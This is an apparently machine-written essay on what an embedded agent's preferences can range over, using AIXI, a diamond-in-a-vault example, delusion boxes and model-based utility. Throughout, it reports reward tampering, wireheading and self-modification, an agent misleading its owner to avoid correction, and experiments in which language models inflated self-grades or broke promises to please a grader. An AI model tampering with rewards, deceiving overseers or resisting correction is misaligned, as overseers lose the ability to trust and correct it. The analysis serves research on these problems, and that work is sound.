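# What an embedded agent's preferences can be defined over: observations, world states, programs or policies

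## The choice to be made and two tests for it

Decision theorists and AI researchers usually describe what an agent wants using a utility function, which assigns each possible outcome a number that is higher the more the agent prefers it. An agent here is anything that chooses between courses of action, such as a person, a firm, a robot or a program. Most of the theory is about how these numbers combine with probabilities and which patterns of preference they can represent. What counts as an outcome gets less attention, and theories of agency differ on it. The candidates include the readings of the agent's sensors, the state of the world, the run of a program and the agent's own outputs.

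A thermostat's goal could be a certain temperature in the room or a certain reading on its sensor. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, an essay that sorts agents by what they value, favours the sensor reading (or, just as simply, the corresponding internal state), because a thermostat responds only to the air right around it. The choice matters little for a thermostat but more for an embedded agent, which is part of the world it acts on and runs on machinery in that world. Such an agent may be able to reach its own sensors. It also has limited memory and computing power, so people can write down preferences it cannot evaluate.

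### Utility and expected utility

A ranking of outcomes is enough for an agent that knows where each choice leads, but not for one that is uncertain. *Values*, a short introduction to how agents represent their goals, gives the example of an agent that can go left, which leaves everything as it is, or right, which leads to something better or something worse. To decide, the agent needs to know how much better and how much worse, and a ranking doesn't contain that. The usual remedy is to maximize expected utility. For each option, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products, then takes the option with the highest total.

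The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows where such numbers can come from. Suppose you like Cardiff best as a holiday destination, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and you are indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok then lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on your scale. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, the lottery is worth 1/4 · 0 + 3/4 · 1 = 3/4, and so is Bangkok. The zero and the unit are arbitrary. If Amsterdam is at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok is at 4.

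In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when an agent's preferences fit this pattern. They set four conditions on preferences over lotteries on a finite set of outcomes. The agent can compare any two lotteries. Its preferences are transitive. If it ranks B between A and C, some lottery over A and C is as good as B. Mixing the same third prize into two lotteries, with the same probability, does not reverse their order. An agent meets all four conditions exactly when its ranking of the lotteries matches their expected utility under some utility function on the outcomes.

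The four conditions apply to outcomes that have already been chosen, and none of the conditions restricts what those outcomes are. An agent can meet them by having orderly preferences among either camera images or the things in front of the camera.

Later theorists started from different primitives but left this gap open. Leonard Savage (1954) took outcomes and states of the world as primitives and treated an act as a function from states to outcomes. Richard Jeffrey (1965) let agents rank propositions, with acts among them. Savage's theory does require the description of an outcome to include everything that matters to the agent. "I drink lemonade this weekend" is too coarse if the agent values lemonade more in hot weather. But to write such a description, the modeller must already know what matters. Economists commonly define preferences over bundles of goods and face the same difficulty.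 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of someone whose preference between a batch of wood and a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to heat a house or build one.

### Agents outside their world and agents inside it

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game. He sees the screen, presses the buttons and can hold the whole game in his head, and nothing that happens in the game can affect his brain. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. Her action is itself a fact about that world, and because she is smaller than the world, she can't hold an accurate and detailed model of it.

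Between Alexei and his game runs a Cartesian boundary: the simplifying assumption that agent and world are separate and meet only through actions and observations. The sequence of actions and observations that they exchange is a history. The plainest case of an agent with such a boundary is AIXI, an idealized agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 and that *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still presents as the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence. At each step AIXI sends out an action $a$ and gets back an observation $o$ and a numerical reward $r$. At step $k$, with $m$ as the last step, it chooses

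$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. Each $q$ is a program that might be the world. A universal computer $U$ runs it on the agent's actions and outputs observations and rewards. AIXI keeps every program that fits the history and gives a program of $\ell(q)$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so a program ten bits shorter counts 1,024 times as much. The square bracket adds up the rewards still to come. The alternating sums and maxima describe how AIXI plans. It works backwards from the last step to the present one, averaging over what the world may send back and picking the best action in response to each possibility.

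AIXI's design therefore fixes what it values, namely a number that arrives over its input channel. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) instead uses a utility function that gives any finite history a number between 0 and 1, with AIXI's reward as a special case. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend AIXI to utilities over infinite histories as well, partly because they worry that a reward maximizer would seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards they gave it. These functions still rank only what passes between the agent and its environment.

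No physical agent is in AIXI's position. AIXI is uncomputable but considers only computable worlds, so none of those worlds could contain it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that a world containing a second AIXI therefore falls outside the class the first one considers, and the theorems about how well the first one does no longer apply. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call AIXI a Cartesian dualist because nothing in its environment can overwrite its policy, the rule that gives its output for every input it might receive.

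Demski and Garrabrant describe an embedded agent as one that has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of the same sort of parts as everything else. The first two properties matter most for a utility function. Without well-defined channels, there is no protected channel for the reward. And because the agent is smaller than its environment, it cannot hold the complete state of the world, which a utility function over world states takes as its input.

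### What a preference can rank

*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* draws the boundary between agent and environment anyway and uses it to identify four candidates: environmental states outside the boundary, the agent's internal states (such as memories and beliefs) inside it, observations coming in, and actions going out. The four form a loop: the environment affects what the agent observes, the observation changes its internal state, the internal state leads to an action, and the action changes the environment. A utility function can be defined over any of the four.

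The paperclip maximizer, a standard example in AI safety, defines its utility over the environment and counts the paperclips in the universe. Meditation bot cares about its internal states and wants only inner peace. Virtual reality bot cares about its observations and would like to build a perfect simulation to observe. Twitch bot cares about its actions. It has no sensors, one internal state and two available actions, twitching and not twitching, and it prefers to twitch. Many agents combine these kinds of preference. For example, a utilitarian who refuses to break certain rules cares about both the state of the world and her own actions.

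An agent's preferences can also be defined over programs or whole policies. In Demski and Garrabrant's example for programs, an agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. They write its universe as a small program that returns 10 if the agent's program returns 10, and 5 if it returns 5. The agent's utility is whatever the universe program returns, so it values the result of a computation that includes its own code. An agent that seeks a human overseer's approval ordinarily picks the single action that gets the most approval. If its utility is instead defined over its policy, it implements the decision rule that gets the most approval as a whole.

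The essay on Cartesian world models acknowledges that its boundary between agent and environment is part of the model, not of the world itself. For an embedded agent, a camera image is a pattern of charge on a chip, a belief is a state of some memory, and a twitch is a physical movement. All of these are states of the environment if the description is fine enough. The classification therefore applies to things in a model of the world, and it is still useful because a utility function has to get its inputs from a model.

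Behaviour seldom reveals which kind of preference an agent has. In the essay's example, a woman named Alice refuses to enter a perfect simulation. The natural reading is that she cares about the real world, but a utility function over observations would produce exactly the same behaviour if it gave a very low score to the observation of stepping into the simulator. The only objection to this second utility function is that it is clumsier. Designers should worry about a simpler case, in which an agent that values its observations acts just like one that values the world because it has not yet discovered that it can fool its sensors.

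### Valuing one thing and choosing between others

An agent can value one kind of thing and choose between another. A paperclip maximizer might interact with the world only through a computer. It would value paperclips, see a screen of 1080 by 1920 pixels, and choose between keystrokes and mouse movements. An agent following updateless decision theory decides how best to respond to observations before they arrive. It chooses between whole policies, but values the states of the world they lead to. An agent could also value having a certain policy and choose between single actions to secure it, for instance by rewriting its own source code.

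The agent with the two bills shows that a failure can come entirely from how an agent chooses. Demski and Garrabrant have it look for proofs of statements of the form "if I return 5 the universe returns x, and if I return 10 it returns y". If it finds one with x larger than y it returns 5, and otherwise it returns 10. By Löb's theorem, a result about what formal systems can prove about their own proofs, a long enough search turns up a proof that 5 yields 5 and 10 yields 0, so the agent takes the five dollars. The statement it proved is then true, because the agent never returns 10 and a conditional with a false first half is true whatever the second half is. The agent's preference for more money over less is sound. It fails because of how it reasons about an action it does not take, and changing the inputs of its utility function would not obviously help.

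### The two tests

The first test for a proposed preference is whether the agent can evaluate it, or at least estimate it, from its observations, its model and limited computation. According to *Values*, an agent's values must ultimately refer to its world model, which is an enormously reduced and probably lossy picture of the world. "The number of paperclips in the universe" is a clear function, but no agent could compute it. A real maximizer would count paperclips in some abstraction and hope the abstraction was good. There are also utility functions that no program can approximate, however long it runs, so continuity and computability are part of the test.

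Often the agent has only an estimate, because the quantity that matters is a latent variable, which the agent infers rather than observes directly. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather station whose wind gauge jams and reads "no wind". A capable agent can still judge the wind from the other instruments.

The second test is whether the people who specified the preference get what they intended when the agent optimizes it. One can apply it by asking, as Demski and Garrabrant recommend, what would happen if the agent really did maximize the function. Under Goodhart's law, a measure that tracks a goal under ordinary conditions tends to stop tracking it once someone optimizes the measure. Suppose AIXI's programmers press a reward button whenever it does something they like. The presses track what the programmers want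 until AIXI takes control of the button, which earns it more reward than pleasing them does.

A preference can pass one test and fail the other. AIXI can easily evaluate its reward because it receives the reward as a number, but the button example shows how badly pursuing that reward can turn out. Twitch bot can evaluate its preference without any sensors, and the preference also passes the second test if someone wanted a machine that twitches.

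The tests also interact, because an agent that can only estimate its utility will end up optimizing the estimate, and an estimate that is accurate in most cases can still be a poor thing to maximize. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to picking a basketball team by height. Tall people are better at basketball on average, but a team of the very tallest will play worse than the general trend suggests, since selecting for extreme height also selects people whose height overstates their ability. A Bayesian estimate discounts for this noise and so removes the predictable part of the shortfall, but it is often intractable to compute and is trustworthy only if the agent's prior assumptions reflect the world well enough.

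### A diamond in a vault

A standard example from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a diamond in a vault watched by cameras. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* supposes a machine-learning system that is excellent at predicting what the cameras will see over the next hour. ARC wants to separate the predictions in which the diamond really stays in the vault from those in which it only appears to stay, because someone has tampered with the cameras or left a fake. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows about events off camera. The problem summary in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* explains why the difference matters for planning. If people search for actions whose predicted footage looks good to them, some of the actions they find will produce good footage by interfering with the cameras.

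A smaller version, with invented numbers, has one agent, one camera and two plans. Under GUARD the agent protects the diamond, which stays in the vault with probability 0.9, and the camera shows the truth. Under PHOTO the agent puts a picture of the diamond in front of the lens. The camera then shows a diamond no matter what, and the real one stays with probability 0.5. The agent knows these odds, which leave three possible results:

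| Plan | Diamond there, diamond on camera | Diamond gone, none on camera | Diamond gone, diamond on camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| PHOTO | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The owner wants the diamond to be in the vault. The agent can judge whether it is there from the odds in its model and, once it has acted, from a camera image. After PHOTO, that image is the same whether or not the diamond is there.

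## Choosing between what the sensors report and what the model infers

The simplest utility function for the agent in the vault gives 1 if the camera shows a diamond and 0 if it doesn't. The camera shows one with probability 0.9 under GUARD and with probability 1 (0.5 + 0.5) under PHOTO, so the agent puts a picture in front of the lens. The owner's utility function gives 1 if the diamond is in the vault, whatever the camera shows, so PHOTO's expected utility for the owner is only 0.5.

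| Plan | Utility over the camera image | Utility over the state of the vault |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| PHOTO | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Both functions give GUARD the same score because the image matches the vault under GUARD. If the owner saw the agent guard the diamond, they could not tell which function it was maximizing. An agent that chooses PHOTO knows that the diamond will be gone half the time, but its utility function takes only the image as input, so this knowledge does not affect its choice.

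### Utility over observations and histories

AIXI, which values only the reward it receives, has a utility function over observations. Dewey (2011), in *Learning what to value*, objected to agents of this design, which researchers call reinforcement-learning agents. He argued that they will alter their environment to get the rewards without doing what their designers wanted. His replacement has no reward channel. The designers write a utility function $U$ into the agent, and $U$ takes the whole history as input, actions included, up to some last step. After a history $h$ the agent chooses

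$$a^* = \arg\max_{a}\sum_{h'} P(h' \mid h a)\,U(h')$$

where $h'$ runs over the complete histories that could still follow. This is the usual expected-utility rule, with complete histories as the outcomes.

Defining utility over histories makes a difference when programmers reward an agent by pressing a button. AIXI chooses the actions it expects to get the button pressed, by whatever means. The designers of a history-based agent can give points for a press that follows good work and none for a press that follows the agent's seizure of the button, so that seizing it gains the agent nothing. But they must anticipate that trick and every other one that would leave a good-looking history.

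Utilities over observations and histories do well on the first test. The agent has its history already and needs no theory of the world to read it. The inputs also stay defined when the agent's model changes. A camera image is the same grid of pixel values whether the agent thinks of the world as solid objects, as particles or as something no physicist has thought of yet, whereas a goal about diamonds needs translating into each new model. (Utilities over infinite histories can still be uncomputable, which is a separate difficulty.)

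This independence from any theory of the world helps the agent more than it helps the designer. Bill Hibbard, in *Model-based Utility Functions*, asks how anyone could write a good function of observations without knowing something about the environment that produces them. A designer who rewards images of a diamond is assuming that diamonds cause such images and that little else does. The choice of function builds in that assumption, and the agent can't check it. Defining utility over histories also doesn't restrict the agent much, since any behaviour fits some such utility function.

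### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau generalized the trick with the photograph in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They split the environment into an inner environment, which contains everything the designers care about, and a "delusion box" between it and the agent's sensors. Each action consists of an ordinary action sent to the inner environment and a small program $d$ for the box to run. When the inner environment outputs the observation $o^e$, the agent receives $d(o^e)$. At first $d$ leaves every observation unchanged, but the agent can replace it with any program, including one that ignores $o^e$.

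The delusion box stands for anything that lets an agent control its own inputs, such as access to the hardware that delivers its reward. According to the wiki entry *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. Ring and Orseau examined the question for four agents based on AIXI that differ only in their utility functions and in how they weight the future.

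Their reinforcement-learning agent, of which AIXI is a special case, programs the box to deliver the maximum reward of 1 at every step. It does so once it is confident enough that the box exists. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to this and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least $P \cdot 1$ per step. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)\cdot 1$, even if the agent would get full reward in every world that has no box. The first quantity exceeds the second when

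$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

An agent that earns 0.5 on average will therefore use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure of it, and one that earns 0.9 will do so by the time it is about 91% sure. An agent that does its job well switches later, but exploring the environment can bring $P$ as close to 1 as it needs. An agent has nothing to gain from the box only if it already earns the full reward without it.

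The goal-seeking agent gets its utility once, when its observations first meet some condition, and every step of delay halves the value. It uses the box if faking the observations takes less time than reaching the goal. Suppose three observations are enough to meet the condition and the honest route takes ten steps. The box is then worth at least $P \cdot 2^{-3}$, against at most $2^{-10}$ for the honest route, so the agent uses the box whenever $P$, the probability it gives the box, is above 1/128. It will use the box at a much lower probability than the reward agent would, because its honest route is so slow.

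A third agent wants to predict its next observation correctly. It keeps making mistakes in the real world, so it programs the box to output an easily predicted sequence and never errs again. It doesn't need to work out what the inner environment is like, and it makes fewer mistakes learning that the box exists than it would learning the environment's exact laws.

The knowledge-seeking agent, by contrast, wants observations that rule out as many environments as possible, and a box running the agent's own program can't tell it anything about the inner environment. Ring and Orseau conclude that an optimal agent of this kind will not use the box consistently. They call their results "statements" and support them with "arguments", most of which are not full proofs, though the reasoning about the reward agent needs little more than the inequality above. The knowledge-seeking agent isn't much help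 to the owner of the vault, who wants an agent that cares about a diamond rather than about gaining information.

The reward agent can cheat by overwriting only its reward and leaving the rest of its observations intact, while the other two agents that cheat have to replace what they observe. This difference becomes important when Ring and Orseau let the environment read and overwrite the agent's code, as a real environment could. In a simplified case where the only alternative program is a "simpleton" that repeats one fixed action, the optimal reward agent sets its reward to 1 and keeps it there for as long as its code survives. Its reward is then 1 exactly when its code is intact. An agent whose only aim is to survive has the same utility function, so the two behave identically. Under these conditions, designers who used reward to get an agent to guard a diamond would end up with one that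 uses its intact observations to protect its own code.

### Computing utility from a model

The agent that plans PHOTO knows that its history will include putting the picture there. A utility function over whole histories could therefore score "picture placed, diamond on camera" at 0.5, the chance that the real diamond is still in the vault. The owner could set that number by hand, but she would need another for every trick she could think of. In Hibbard's proposal, the agent calculates these numbers from its own model of the world in two steps.

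First it infers the model. Out of all candidate programs $q$ for the environment, it picks the one that best explains the history, weighing how well the program predicts the history against how plausible the program was beforehand (shorter programs being more plausible):

$$\lambda(h) = \arg\max_{q} P(h\mid q)\,\rho(q)$$

Then it computes utility from the internal states of that model. A model $q$ includes variables the agent does not observe, and the same history may be compatible with many sequences $z$ of their values. The agent gives each combination of history and sequence a utility $u_q(h,z)$ and averages:

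$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z)$$

In the vault, $z$ is whether the diamond is there, and $u_q$ is 1 if it is. After GUARD and an image of a diamond, the model assigns probability 1 to the diamond being in the vault, so $u(h) = 1$. After GUARD and an empty image, $u(h) = 0$. After PHOTO, the image carries no information and $u(h) = 0.5$. The expected utilities are 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 0 = 0.9 for GUARD and 1 · 0.5 = 0.5 for PHOTO, which match the owner's figures. Because $u(h)$ is still a function of the history, the agent can compute it from the information it has. Hibbard's result doesn't contradict Ring and Orseau's because their deluded agents computed utility from observations alone, whereas his utility function also depends on the actions that produced them.

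An agent that learns its model from experience doesn't have the model yet when its designers write the utility function, so they can't refer to the model's variables by name. Instead, they write a specification of the thing they care about, such as a description or some images. The agent follows a training utility that makes it explore until some step $M$. Then it matches the specification to a structure in its learned model and switches to the utility function its designers intended. If nothing in the model fits, the agent either fails or keeps learning in case something fits later.

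### A worked example

*Model-based Utility Functions* gives two examples. The simpler one has a world with a true-or-false variable $s$ and two other variables that act as a clock. Every fourth step, $s$ gets a new random value, which it keeps until the next change. The agent has one sensor, $o$, which normally shows $s$. If the agent sets its switch $b$ to true, $o$ instead shows a value $c$ that the agent has chosen, so $b$ and $c$ together are a delusion box. The agent also places a bet $a$ at each step. Under its specification, the agent gets 1 if its last bet matches "the environment variable that is observed" and 0 otherwise.

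To apply this, the agent has to discover that $s$ and $o$ are different, which it can do by playing with the box. If it flips $o$ for a step or two and then turns the box off, $o$ returns to its earlier value, so something other than $o$ must have stored that value. The shortest model that accounts for this has a separate variable for $s$, and the description "the environment variable that is observed" matches that variable.

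With the box off, the agent bets correctly on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the fourth, when $s$ gets its new value. Its average utility is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. With the box permanently on, it can no longer follow $s$ and its bets succeed only half the time, so it leaves the box off. If the designers had defined the utility over $o$ instead, the agent could turn the box on, set $c$ to match its last bet, and score 1 at every step.

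In Hibbard's other example, the agent bets on a variable that neither of its two sensors shows. It has to infer the value from a pattern in the other two variables, and the pattern fails at random on one step in a hundred. Again, the agent needs an accurate estimate of the hidden variable to score well, and turning on the box would make that estimate less accurate.

The agent values accurate observations only as far as its bets require them. In the simpler example, it needs to look only once every four steps, when $s$ has taken its new value. On the other three steps, the box would neither harm nor help it. Hibbard acknowledges more generally that if the world is deterministic and the agent has learned its laws, further observation has no value to the agent. The vault agent rejects PHOTO for a different reason: its utility depends on the diamond itself, which is more likely to survive under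 GUARD.

These results depend on several assumptions. Each specification has to match exactly one variable. The agent has to learn the right model, which Hibbard argues is very likely given enough training but does not prove. No known algorithm finds the best program $\lambda(h)$ in general. Designers have to know enough about the world to write a specification, so the method won't work in arbitrary environments, though Hibbard expects it to work for agents built to act in the physical world. He presents two examples but no theorem covering a broad class of agents.

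The most restrictive assumption in both examples may be that the agent's actions do not affect the world's hidden variables. If the agent could stop $s$ from changing, it would win every bet and raise its score from 0.875 to 1 without any delusion. Whether that is a clever solution or a new way of cheating depends on why the designers wanted the bets. Basing utility on the state of the world removes the reward for fooling the sensors, but the agent may still bring about the specified state in a way nobody intended.

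### Why the agent leaves its utility function alone

An agent that can't gain from false inputs might still change its own utility function. Suppose the vault agent has a third plan, REWRITE, in which it edits its code so that its utility is always 1 and then neglects the diamond, which stays in the vault with probability 0.5. The edited function would give this plan a score of 1, but the agent's present function gives it 0.5, less than GUARD's 0.9. An agent that compares plans using its present function therefore guards the diamond.

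*Model-based Utility Functions* proves a more general result, that the agent never switches away from the policy it has chosen. The agent chooses an action together with the policy it will follow from then on, and values both with its current utility function. Suppose that at some point it could do strictly better by switching to another policy. The advantage must appear after some next observation, since the utility of the history so far is the same either way. But at that later point the original policy would have picked the best available option, which is a contradiction. The proof assumes a constant discount rate, an agent that changes itself only for a strict improvement, and an environment that cannot read or write the agent's program. An embedded agent doesn't satisfy the last condition, because its program is stored in the world it acts on.

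Other designs do not have this protection. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarizes a 2016 comparison of three kinds of agent by Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter. They found that self-modification was harmless for an agent that evaluates futures with its current utility function, but dangerous for a "hedonistic" agent, which uses its future one and would choose REWRITE. An "ignorant" agent does not account for the effects of self-modification, so it is indifferent to changes that could ruin it and may make one by accident.

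In a short later note, Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, offers himself as an example. He doesn't take up methamphetamine because his model of the world predicts that he would stop caring about his health and his wife, and he cares about them now. (Wireheading is the usual name for this sort of short cut. It comes from a 1954 experiment in which rats pressed a bar to send current into the reward centres of their own brains.)

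The theorem does not depend on what the utility function takes as input, so it covers reward maximizers too. A reward maximizer has no motive to alter its utility function, but it can still feed that function false rewards. To prevent both problems, an agent must judge plans by its present utility function, and that function must be one whose value false inputs can't raise.

Dewey's paper contains an agent that seems to break the rule, because it is unsure what its utility function should be and learns more as it goes. Suppose the vault also holds a ruby, the agent can guard only one stone, and it doesn't know which one the owner cares about. If it evaluated plans with its present half-and-half mixture of the two goals, it would see no point in asking her. Dewey's agent evaluates each possible future with the probabilities that future would justify:

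$$\sum_{h'} P(h'\mid ha)\sum_{U}P(U\mid h')\,U(h')$$

If she answers "the ruby", the ruby gets nearly all the weight, so asking is worthwhile. But the inner sum is still a fixed function of the history, and the rule for learning is part of the agent's current utility function, so the argument against REWRITE still applies. If the probabilities obey the ordinary rules of evidence, the agent also can't plan to make a convenient goal more probable, because the expected change in any probability is zero before the evidence arrives.

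### When the model is wrong

All of this depends on the model's accuracy. Hibbard's note gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and may shoot himself trying to dry his hair. Hibbard thinks that agents with inaccurate models will fail in much simpler ways than wireheading. That is probably true of gross errors, but the errors that matter for choosing between sensor reports and model inferences are smaller, and they can restore the motive to wirehead.

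If nobody interfered with the camera while the vault agent was learning, its model might contain a single variable that the owner interprets as "diamond in the vault" but that actually tracks the image. If the specification matches this variable, the agent's utility is formally over a state of the world, yet PHOTO still scores 1, as it did when the utility was over the image. The agent has brought about the state that is labeled good in its model, so from its own perspective it isn't deceiving itself.

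The agent may then have a reason to mislead its owner. If she inspects the vault and finds a photograph, she will change the agent's utility function, which is a loss under its current function. The reasoning that makes REWRITE unattractive applies equally to corrections from outside. *The Veto Variable* makes the general point that an agent has an instrumental incentive to modify the enforcement of a goal when the people enforcing it are an obstacle to achieving it. An agent with a perfect model and the right specification would seldom face this conflict, but one with a slightly wrong specification would be just as firmly attached to the wrong goal.

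Hibbard's first step, in which the agent keeps only the most probable program, creates a smaller problem. Suppose the agent is 60% sure that it is seeing the real diamond. If it then uses only the program in which the diamond is real, it assigns a value of 1 where it should assign 0.6. An agent that averages over all its candidate programs can't expect to raise its own estimate by controlling what evidence it sees. Hibbard's agent has no such guarantee, and might find it worthwhile to stop looking while the favourable program is only slightly more probable than the alternative.

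### Systems that reward has trained

So far the utility function has been something the designers write down and the agent maximizes, but language models aren't built that way. In practical reinforcement learning, the model produces some behaviour, a grader scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reward shapes what such a system becomes, but the system need not value reward at all. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) accept that a model can consistently take actions that earn high reward without reasoning about reward or having any internal representation of it. They also cite an agent that was supposed to learn to collect a coin but learned to run to the right instead. The agent didn't value the coin and, as far as anyone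 can tell, didn't value the reward either.

If Turner is right, the arguments about AIXI and the delusion box don't automatically apply to trained networks. AIXI takes control of the button because it computes that doing so would increase its reward. A trained network that has never touched the button has never been reinforced for doing so. It might still come to value reward, since seeking reward works in almost every training environment. Whether it does is an empirical question, and several recent experiments offer evidence.

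Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, gave two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, control of their score. The models did three tasks (judging the sentiment of film reviews, single-digit arithmetic and one-sentence news summaries) under three conditions. In the control condition, an external measure of quality supplied the reward. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the "selfgrade" condition, the model's grade was its reward. Over 500 rounds of training on summaries, Llama's reward in the selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed around 0.05. In the control condition, both reward and accuracy were about 0.20.

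In the selfgrade condition, where the models' own grades were the reward, grades on summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.92. The gap was already about 0.55 in the honest condition because the models were overconfident, so control of the reward accounts for the remaining 0.37 or so. On sentiment, where right and wrong answers are clear, the selfgrade gap was only about 0.20. Mistral inflated its grades on arithmetic but still got 75% of the answers right.

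Africa and Ting also prove that if a tampering action is always available and always earns the maximum reward of 1, while honest work earns at most $r < 1$, then tampering is better by at least $1-r$ at every step. Their models behaved roughly as this predicts, but the models needn't have valued reward. The training algorithm strengthens whatever output came before an above-average reward, and in the selfgrade condition that output was by construction a high grade. A model with no notion of reward would therefore also drift towards writing high grades.

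*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) describes an experiment that separates being shaped by a reward from maximizing it. Small agents in a grid world had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They earned reward for finishing and for relieving three artificial needs that grew over time. Some agents also had an action that reset all three needs at once. Agents with that action solved the task in 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 for agents without it. At first, this looks like classic wireheading.

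But the reward did not favour pressing reset over finishing the task. An agent could earn at most 0.75 from its needs in an episode, however often it pressed reset. On every one of the 200 layouts Metoyer checked, it could earn at least 1.46 by pressing reset once or twice and then finishing the task. The trained agents earned about 0.7. Their behaviour was close to random, and in some settings they pressed reset less often than a random agent would. When each press reduced the reward by 0.1, all 20 runs in the setting he tested solved the task again, compared with 1 of 20 when there was no penalty. An agent maximizing this reward would have tampered a little and then gone to the goal, but these agents had learned only to keep their needs low, so it is wrong to call them reward maximizers. They are very small systems, though, and the result is little evidence of what preferences a large model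 might develop.

At first, language models rarely tampered with their own reward, and researchers had to set up the conditions for it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, who trained models on a series of environments that were easier and easier to game. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward function in under 1% of trials, without having been trained to do so. Further training against gaming did not eliminate the behaviour. The main limitation, according to the review, is that such a curriculum may not arise naturally.

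Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, have the best evidence so far on what such a model is aiming at. As in the vault example, a model that wants what its developers want behaves like one that wants a high score whenever the grader rewards the right thing. The researchers separated the two by changing what the model believes about the grader. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and articles, saying that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. They used training instead of putting the information in the prompt because a capable model may recognize a test and act accordingly.

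They then gave both copies a coding task in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool but can finish only by using it. The models were snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that had included no safety training. A late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. A second task, which tempted the model to falsify reports, gave the same pattern. The pattern also held for trivial matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. During training, the model came to give the grader's supposed preference more weight relative to those of users, leadership and European law, while the balance among those three changed comparatively little.

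This evidence comes from one training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks, and training on the invented documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs. Still, it is hard to explain the late snapshot's behaviour as habits strengthened by reward, because both copies had the same habits before training on the documents, and only their beliefs about the grader were meant to differ afterwards. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that steering Claude Fable 5 against its internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. Turner's warning against assuming that trained systems value reward still holds, but some of them do appear to represent the grader and act on their beliefs about what it rewards.

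Such a model is less like AIXI than it looks. No reward arrived during the promise test, so the model could not have been responding to a reward input. It acted on a belief about how a grader would judge the result, and that judgement is a latent variable. If this is a preference, it is closer to Hibbard's kind than to AIXI's. Hibbard's remedy only stops an agent from gaining by fooling itself, so an agent that cares about a grader's judgement can still gain by fooling the grader, and it needs an accurate model of the grader to do it.

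The experiment cannot show whether the model wants the verdict for its own sake. A model that satisfied graders as a means to something else, such as preventing further training from changing it, would give the same answers. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one of the researchers who studied o3's reasoning about reward rejects the common reading that the model merely seeks reward within each episode, and thinks the correct interpretation is "we can't tell what it is".

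## Keeping the goal defined when the agent's model changes

An agent that computes its utility from a model, as Hibbard's does, needs the model to contain the things its utility function refers to. An agent that learns will sometimes replace its model with a better one, which may describe the world using different things and states. These things and states are the model's ontology. If the agent's utility function loses its inputs when the ontology changes, the agent faces what de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called an ontological crisis.

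His example is an agent that knows classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a particular temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move, so the programmers write the utility function in terms of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics. Atoms are not clear-cut objects in its new ontology, which may not mention them at all. The agent may now predict thermometer readings better, but it can't assign utilities to the states it predicts, so it can't choose between plans.

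A utility function over sensor readings would stay defined when the agent's model changes. De Blanc rejects this solution because the people who build an agent care about the changes it makes to the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes.

Stating the goal in everyday terms also helps. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that everything humans value exists only in high-level models, which contain things like tables and chairs, and that people can therefore keep their values when their knowledge of the low level changes radically. For example, people still wanted warm rooms after physicists discovered quantum mechanics. But high-level concepts also change, and an agent that plans in detail still has to connect them to the contents of its detailed models.

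### Translating new states into old ones

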